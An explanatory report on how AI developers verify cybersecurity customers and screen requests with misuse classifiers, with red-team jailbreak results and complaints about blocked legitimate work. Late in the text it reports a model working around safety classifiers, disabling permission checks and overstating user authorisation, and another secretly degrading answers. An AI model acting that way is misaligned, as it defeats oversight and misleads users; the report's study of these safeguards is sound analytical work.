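Anthropic asks for more specific proof of the work than OpenAI does in its published instructions. A testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public catalogue. A smaller firm without one must have existed for at least a year, advertise its services publicly and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic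 prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

Verification of security controls relies more on the applicant's word. Applicants formally declare that the controls are in place, and Anthropic doesn't say that it inspects their laptops or background checks. Its software does enforce some conditions, including rules for API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, and anybody who copies a key can use it. A customer's workspace stays inactive until its keys meet the rules for its tier. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access no longer permits keys of this kind.

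In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This does more than OpenAI's process to establish that a use is authorised, but Anthropic receives only a promise that this happens, not the approvals. At the highest tier, applicants must also show that they are permitted to test that type of system. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

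### What developers borrowed from banks

When OpenAI introduced its first check, Sean McHale of the consultancy West Monroe compared it to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules meant to prevent money laundering through cryptocurrency. Developers have adopted the basic steps of KYC. They examine an identity document, check a company's details against official records, ask what the customer intends to do, and require more from higher-risk customers. Like banks, they also keep monitoring customers after opening an account.

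These steps lack most of the legal and supervisory support they have in banking. Banks in most countries must by law identify their customers, keep records for years and report suspicious transactions to a government agency. Supervisors inspect the banks' checks and can impose heavy fines. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules and can change them at will, as OpenAI did with the 90-day limit. Their instructions to applicants name no outside body that examines how well the checks work. The US government helps to assess applicants for Specialized Access but doesn't supervise Anthropic's checks as a whole.

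Banks also screen customers against shared sanctions lists, and US law allows them to exchange information about suspected money laundering. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its instructions that it tells the other about applicants it has rejected or customers it has removed. Someone whom one company rejects or removes may therefore be able to apply to the other.

A bank also has more information when it monitors an account, because it sees the amount and recipient of every payment. A developer can see that a customer wants to attack a certain kind of server, but often can't tell who owns it. Even with these advantages, banks struggle with criminals who borrow or buy the accounts of people who passed every check.

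### When the checks fail

The best-known failure involved Anthropic's most restricted model, Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and used it regularly over the next two weeks.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where the model was located. Hackers had obtained the information from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to Bloomberg, the group did not use the model for cyberattacks.

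Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic confirming that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, though the company did not confirm every detail of Bloomberg's story. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

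If the account is right, the group got in through a supplier and never had to pass as a legitimate customer, so a stricter check on the companies in Project Glasswing would not have stopped them. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, also doubted that access could have stayed limited to the right people. He said that thousands of employees at the approved companies could probably use the model, and that each additional company made a leak more likely. This is a good argument for limiting the number of users, as Anthropic later did for its higher tiers. Lindner's claim that China must already have breached the model was speculation.

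By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised, called the fault its own error, and told these users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not say in its notice what the fault was or how many people had lost access. It asked these users to verify again, so the process had most likely approved some accounts without a valid check. If so, some people may have had reduced safeguards without qualifying for them, and legitimate users lost access because of the error.

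Identity checks also fail when the person using the account is not the verified customer. *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* (Tom's Hardware) describes services that resell access to Anthropic's models, partly by using stolen credentials. Physical security keys and approved network addresses make theft harder, but they do much less to stop a customer who shares access willingly. To detect that sharing, the developer has to notice that the account's activity no longer fits the customer it approved.

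### Would access controls solve the dual-use dilemma?

The two programmes put into practice part of what Wybitul proposed in 2025. In that proposal, a developer works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decides which credential users need for each. In its biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of each answer, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. If not, the system can refuse and tell the user which credential is required. In doubtful cases, it can answer but keep a fuller record for review.

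Wybitul treats requests that a model currently refuses separately from those it answers. For refused requests, verification looks like a pure gain, because legitimate users can either prove who they are and get an answer or accept the refusal. This doesn't have to reduce safety, provided that the checks deter nearly all attackers.

Wybitul notes that commercial services can check an ID for less than $2 per user, but expects such checks mainly to discourage misuse and leave a trail for investigators. They would not stop someone willing to use a stolen identity, or their own. Stricter checks would keep out more attackers but also more legitimate users, who would then be no better off than before.

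Requiring verification for requests that a model currently answers would burden users, who would have to prove something to get what they now get freely. Wybitul estimates that a deliberately crude system, which demands verification for every question about pathogens, would affect 0.85% of queries. Wybitul thinks developers would probably accept this, since a published classifier system wrongly refuses around 0.5%.

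The average understates the burden on the people who would bear it. Almost all the affected queries would come from people interested in pathogens, and they might make up most of a virologist's questions in a day. The burden on virologists would depend on how many of them could obtain the certificate, which Wybitul doesn't estimate.

The proposal is more convincing on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. If the sensitive pieces all require a credential, rewording them no longer helps the attacker. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful tasks may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also needs. A developer would then have to require credentials for ordinary science or leave the pieces available to everyone.

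A certificate is also weaker evidence of a customer's purpose than Wybitul's argument requires. Certificates in offensive security show that the holder knows how to break into computers, but so does a capable criminal. The client references and test reports that Anthropic accepts are better evidence because they concern work already done, but they can't establish what a customer will do next. An employee with an excellent record and a grudge against a former employer would pass every check in the proposal, and the system would then answer any question in the approved category.

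Access controls can therefore reduce the number of legitimate requests that a model refuses, and they make misuse riskier and more expensive. They don't solve the dilemma, because the provider still has to guess whether a person will misuse the model, although with more information than the request alone provides.

### Privacy, appeals and people outside institutions

Verification can leave a developer and its suppliers with a person's identity document, their photograph and a record of what they asked. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends analysing use with tools that protect privacy. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user objected that biometric data could end up with strangers if a partner company went bankrupt or was hacked. This is one person's complaint, but the Mercor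 leak shows that information held by an AI company's suppliers can get out.

Location also affects who gets access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and accepts identity documents only from supported countries. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access, according to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a security team can't change its country's laws, however good its own controls are. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and manually approve people who can't get the usual certificates.

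OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants get another attempt. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complains that Persona verified their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still denied them access and gave them no meaningful way to challenge the decision. Another problem is that people outside the company cannot tell from such a post whether OpenAI had a good reason.

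Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. While it reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for. This is more useful than a flat refusal, but Anthropic still decides the second application. Neither company's instructions provide for an appeal to anyone outside the company.

People who don't belong to an institution can get only the lower levels of access. Independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt for bugs for rewards can apply for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access if they have an eligible paid plan or API account. They can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A freelance tester might qualify for Anthropic's middle tier by registering a firm and earning credit for a reported flaw in the firm's name, but would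 still have to meet the security requirements for companies. The restriction is practical because an employer can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them misuses the model, but it also keeps the strongest tools from some volunteers who maintain open-source software.

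## How misuse classifiers work and how well

Most users of a hosted model never apply for verified access, so the developer's misuse classifiers have to score their requests by content alone. The developer chooses the score at which its software intervenes. Lowering this threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

Anthropic has described its method in two papers. Both deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results may not apply to cybersecurity, where most of the disputes in 2026 have arisen.

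### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the prohibited ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to limit false positives by giving the classifier examples of harmless chemistry to compare with the harmful kind.

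The researchers had a language model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, instead of collecting real requests for help with weapons. They then translated and reworded these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generated new attacks, and contractors supplied harmless requests. Because the rules are plain text, the developer can respond to a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples.

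With these examples the researchers trained two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier scores the request. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it, because users expect to see the text as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues got better results in training when they used the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. The highest estimate also suits answers shown as they are written, because the user has already read any harmful text by the time a reassuring final paragraph lowers the latest estimate.

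### What the first version achieved

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and that 183 actively took part. Their task was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all prohibited questions in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

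The participants tried to get answers to ten questions and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Running the model with them took 23.7% more computing power. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

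The 95% figure describes single attempts that Anthropic generated itself, but a determined attacker keeps trying. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. It estimated that the 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

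Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack for two reasons. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Both points are reasonable for weapons, but the first is much weaker for cybersecurity, because someone who asks for an attack program can run it and see within minutes whether it works.

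### Cheaper checks and the model's internal activity

The next version was meant to fix weaknesses in the first and to use less computing power. An answer can look harmless by itself but harmful when read with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. This change increased the computing power needed for the safeguards by 50%.

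Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight check examines every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first check doesn't block anything itself, so its false alarms use some computing time but don't interrupt users. This lets the developer make it very sensitive. In the final system, the first check passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges it received. They note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but with a fast classifier as the first step that detects whether the topic is biology.

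The low-compute check in Anthropic's final system is a linear probe, which computes a score from the model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient learned in training and adds up the results. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma models, a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a small model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

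Two adjustments reduce the probe's false alarms. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not get a whole answer flagged. They also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. An answer that turns harmful usually begins harmlessly, so treating every opening word as harmful would have trained the probe to flag ordinary text.

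For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the second classifier's (45%). The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, the researchers found that the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests, so its errors may affect scientists more than other users.

The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability here means a method that got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

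| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7%. At that cost, the safeguard can be applied to all traffic.

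The evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests because the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about four serious vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the 2025 design in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% counts every request the system would have refused during a month-long trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, including any that really were harmful.

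Testers keep finding ways past classifiers, though paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers tried two methods of attack on a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

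Outsiders have examined parts of this work. British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI attacked various versions of the classifiers, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. But the paper doesn't report the institutes' results separately, and conference reviewers don't have access to Anthropic's traffic. The figures for refusals and computing use are Anthropic's own, and no outsider has published a check of them.

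### Trained refusals and checks across conversations

OpenAI has published less about its classifiers. When it released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activity to detect cyber misuse, but its announcement about Astra doesn't include their catch rate or false-positive rate.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the refusal rates were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure trained refusals, not how much a classifier would have caught before or after the model responded. OpenAI also chose the attacks and ran the tests itself. The rates don't account for legitimate requests that are wrongly refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

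Astra's 91.5% is not comparable with Anthropic's 95%, which concerned a different safeguard, different attacks and a different subject. If a model's refusals and a classifier failed independently, adding a classifier that caught 95% of attacks to Astra would let only about 0.4% get through both. They may not fail independently, because a disguise that misleads the model may well mislead a classifier trained on similar examples.

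OpenAI now monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, to catch harmful tasks spread over several conversations. It has also set Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. A person's earlier behaviour can therefore affect the answer to a new question, even if they have never applied for special access.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate requests if misuse is rare enough. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it would flag 9.5 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

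Among customers who have passed an identity check and described their work, only 1 request in 1,000,000 might be harmful. In a million such requests, the same classifier would still flag about 1,000 legitimate ones but, on average, only 0.95 harmful ones, so about 0.1% of its flags would be right. This share is lower only because harmful requests are rarer, since the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

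This affects where a developer should set the threshold. Imagine a more lenient setting that catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest:

| Per million requests | Public, 10 harmful | Verified customers, 1 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting: harmful requests flagged | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Strict setting: legitimate requests flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lenient setting: harmful requests flagged | 8 | 0.8 |
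| Lenient setting: legitimate requests flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Extra legitimate requests flagged for each extra harmful one | 600 | 6,000 |

For the public, the strict setting catches 1.5 more harmful requests than the lenient one but produces 900 more wrong flags, or 600 for each additional harmful request caught. For verified customers, it produces 6,000 for each. A developer willing to accept 2,000 wrong flags to stop one harmful request should therefore use the strict setting for the public and the lenient one for verified customers. A developer willing to accept 10,000, which might be sensible for biological weapons, should use the strict setting for both.

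The example uses invented rates of misuse and leaves out two differences between the groups. Security professionals send many more requests that look like attacks, so a classifier would probably flag more than 0.1% of their legitimate work, which strengthens the case for leniency. But an attacker who has passed verification may be more skilled than average and do more damage with each answer, which weakens that case.

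Several flags on one account are much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If each ordinary request has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, only about one in 900 people who send 200 ordinary requests a month will collect three or more flags in that month. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests will collect about 19. This calculation treats wrong flags as random, but in practice they cluster on certain users. A virologist may trigger the same classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so virologists would be among the first legitimate users to lose access if a developer closed accounts after three flags.

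### Refusing, handing over or pausing

Since most flags may be wrong, it matters what happens to legitimate users who are flagged. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it chose to have flagged requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them outright, which would have left those users without an answer. The fallback covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

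This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% in the research paper, because a session can contain many requests and a single flag is enough to count it. If a typical session had 20 requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to roughly 0.25% of requests, still five times the research figure. The most likely reason for the gap is that Fable's rules are much broader. The research system was designed to block help with weapons, whereas Fable's safeguards cover a large part of ordinary biology that could also be useful to an attacker. A classifier can apply a broad rule perfectly and still block a lot of legitimate work, so more accurate classifiers alone won't solve the problem.

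Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the fallback. An Opus model reruns the flagged request in the same conversation, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. Opus then stays selected until the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another switch, although editing it often helps. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. By October, Opus 4.8 was still answering flagged cybersecurity requests, but the newer Opus 5 had taken over those about biology and chemistry.

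If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. For API customers, a flagged request stops by default, and their own software has to handle any fallback.

A fallback is usually better than a refusal for someone who needs an answer and can judge its quality, but worse for someone who needs to know exactly which model did the work, such as a researcher running a test. A fallback also reduces what an attacker gains but doesn't always stop the attack. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That model, Opus, has its own safeguards, so Anthropic's case for the fallback depends on Opus being both less dangerous and adequately protected.

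Pausing suits long tasks that a model carries out on its own in many steps. OpenAI uses it with Astra when classifiers find signs in the model's reasoning or actions that it is exceeding its authority, rather than to catch malicious users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that people using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be asked to review a flagged action, while a task run through the API stops. A pause wastes little work if someone is there to respond, but a business that runs tasks overnight may not discover until morning that one has stopped.

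Anthropic reported in its September system card that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model disabled permission checks for its own helper programs. Together, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, counting only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring caught.

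*Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 at first secretly gave worse answers to requests for help building advanced AI. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and many developers objected. Anthropic soon replaced the secret degradation with a visible refusal or fallback. Secret degradation gives an attacker less information than a refusal would, but because so many flags are likely to be wrong, it would mostly mislead honest users, who might build on a poor answer without knowing that a better one existed.

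### Complaints about blocked work

In April 2026 a security worker asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The system blocked the question as prohibited cyber content. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, writes that Anthropic approved the worker for its verification programme a few days later, but warned that some requests, such as writing ransomware, would remain prohibited. Claude Code then wrote ransomware anyway. This is one person's experience with an older model, Opus 4.7, but it includes both a wrongly blocked question and a failure to block a forbidden request.

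After the government's suspension of Fable 5 ended, Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had led to the suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure covers only that one known attack. Users soon complained that Fable had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model itself was unchanged. A classifier had been sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

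Outside tests give some idea of how much performance users can lose to safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered, moving it from second place to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable answered itself and 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks went to Opus, at least three times the share of sessions that Anthropic reported for ordinary use. Both figures could be right, because exam questions are more technical than everyday requests, but they suggest that an average across all users is a poor guide to what a scientist or an engineer will experience.

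The cleanest measurement of how safeguards affect performance comes from Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any consistent gap between their scores should come from their safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which outsiders would have struggled to make without access to Mythos.

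The developers acknowledge that their safeguards block legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer unnecessary fallbacks over time. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity, and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, including in work that appears unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin defended the restrictions to Axios, saying the restricted abilities would also make attackers more effective.

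This defence justifies some false positives, but not any particular number of them. False positives also burden some users more than others. To deter organised attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges for blocked requests in biology, distillation and advanced AI development, where it says false positives are rarest, but not in cybersecurity. A biologist whose question the classifier wrongly blocks may therefore have to pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

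Anthropic has since reduced the blocking, as it said it would. It updated the biology classifier in August, and Help Net Security reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Most blocks probably affect legitimate users, so most of this reduction probably helps them. But the figures include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and a developer can always reduce blocks by raising the threshold, which lets more misuse through. No outside test has confirmed the reduction or Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are just as robust.

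Some defensive work still triggers a fallback. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application harder to attack went to Opus 4.8. He also cautions that individual users can't infer their own chance of a block from the 55% overall reduction in false positives in Anthropic's trials. A security team could learn more by running a month of its own past requests through both versions.

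Verifying customers reduces how often classifiers interrupt legitimate work but doesn't end these interruptions. Anthropic warns approved members of its Cyber Verification Program that classifiers may still block security work that their access level permits.

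## What approval unlocks

To give approved customers more access, a developer can loosen or switch off the classifiers around a model that the public also uses, or it can train a permissive model. Anthropic loosens the classifiers, which is the difference between Mythos and Fable. OpenAI uses both methods, removing the screening around some general models for Daybreak Blue and adding permissive models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber for Daybreak Red.

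### OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests

OpenAI compared the two methods in the internal test of sensitive requests mentioned earlier, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The full results also cover GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older permissive model:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
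| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI created and ran the test and published the results in its announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber. It didn't give the number of requests or explain how it decided whether an answer was complete. The test measures a model's willingness to answer more than its skill. A model that complied with every request would score 100%, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses the requests it should refuse.

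Blue's gain of half a percentage point is weak evidence of how much it helps with ordinary defensive work, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses nearly all the requests in this test. The model usually complies with requests for malware analysis or patch checking, so the screening is more likely than the model to block them. If a security team sent 100 such requests, the screening stopped ten, and the model would have refused only one of those ten, Blue would let nine more through.

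Those numbers are invented, and OpenAI's announcement contains no real ones for routine work. One practical example comes from Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who told Infosecurity Magazine that staff at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models while responding to an attack on the company. He thought Blue solved that problem.

Training a model to be permissive doesn't always make it permissive enough. GPT-5.5-Cyber still failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests, and security researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals.

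### Cost, precision and leaks

A permissive model takes more work than a looser classifier because the developer has to train it, test it separately and eventually replace it. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber against its capability thresholds before launch, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027.

The extra training can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one test, ExploitGym. It did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also came first on the harder ExploitBench under the standard step limit. These results from OpenAI contradict Infosecurity Magazine's report that GPT-5.6-Cyber won every test.

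Classifiers are more precise than training in one respect, because a developer can relax the rules for one subject without changing the others. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program doesn't change the company's biology safeguards. But if the model itself refuses a request, loosening a classifier won't help. Training can reduce those refusals, although its effects are harder to confine to the intended requests and apply to everyone who uses that model. A developer that wants different rules for different customers of a permissive model still needs classifiers or other controls around it.

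Under both methods, someone who steals an approved customer's login can do whatever that customer could until the developer closes the account. The methods differ more when a member of the public finds a jailbreak. A user who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the same weights that Mythos customers use, with only the trained refusals left as a safeguard. A user who gets past the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol reaches a model that declines almost everything in OpenAI's test. Jailbreaks often defeated those refusals in OpenAI's tests, but the public has no access to the more willing model.

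Theft of the weights would be worse with a permissive model. The developer's classifiers wouldn't block misuse of either kind of model after a theft, but the thief could use the permissive one immediately, whereas they would first have to fine-tune a general model to remove its refusals.

### What Daybreak changes for each model

By November 2026, Daybreak approval had different effects on different models. "Reduced refusals" is OpenAI's term for relaxed treatment of cyber requests.

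| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
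| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI hasn't explained why most of its newer models keep standard safeguards under Blue. For Astra, it says only that they apply "at this time" and that it is working to change this. The most likely reason is that Blue admits individuals and requires less proof than Red, while the newer models can do more damage. Astra's Critical rating fits this explanation. A model's age also seems to matter, because OpenAI relaxes safeguards for Blue customers on GPT-6 Sol but not on its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

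OpenAI's Blue customers have to choose between a newer model with full safeguards and an older one that refuses less. In Anthropic's programme, every tier includes the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines how far its safeguards loosen. A verified individual can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while relaxed access to OpenAI's newest models generally requires an organisation with Red approval.

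After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for specific users or for an API project, which is a section of the customer's account with its own keys. OpenAI doesn't allow it to be enabled for the default project. Codex has a switch for relaxed treatment, which is off by default. In the API, the customer's software can specify the treatment for each request.

This matters because many companies use one OpenAI account both for their own staff and for products they sell. If approval covered the whole account, a stranger using a company's customer-service chatbot might reach a model with relaxed safeguards. Keeping the setting off in other projects also limits what a thief can do with a key stolen from one of them. OpenAI used to give API requests the highest available Daybreak tier if the customer's software didn't specify one. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such requests get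 standard safeguards, so a programmer who forgets to specify a tier may get an unnecessary refusal but won't get relaxed safeguards by accident.

Anthropic also requires administrators of API and Enterprise accounts to assign access to particular workspaces or roles. On Team plans, however, approval applies automatically to every user.

### Prohibited and dual-use work at Anthropic

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

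| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
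| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits work that it thinks helps attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past security software. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security professionals, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Verification can provide some of that information, so approval makes the most difference in this category.

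Each tier of the Cyber Verification Program allows more of this work. Defense Access covers malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access adds authorised testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques.

Some work remains off limits to everyone. In an earlier version of the programme, described in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers couldn't use the ordinary application to unlock prohibited uses such as ransomware development. The October rules prohibit activities in every tier including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request with stated malicious intent,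 though this doesn't cover attackers who hide their intent.

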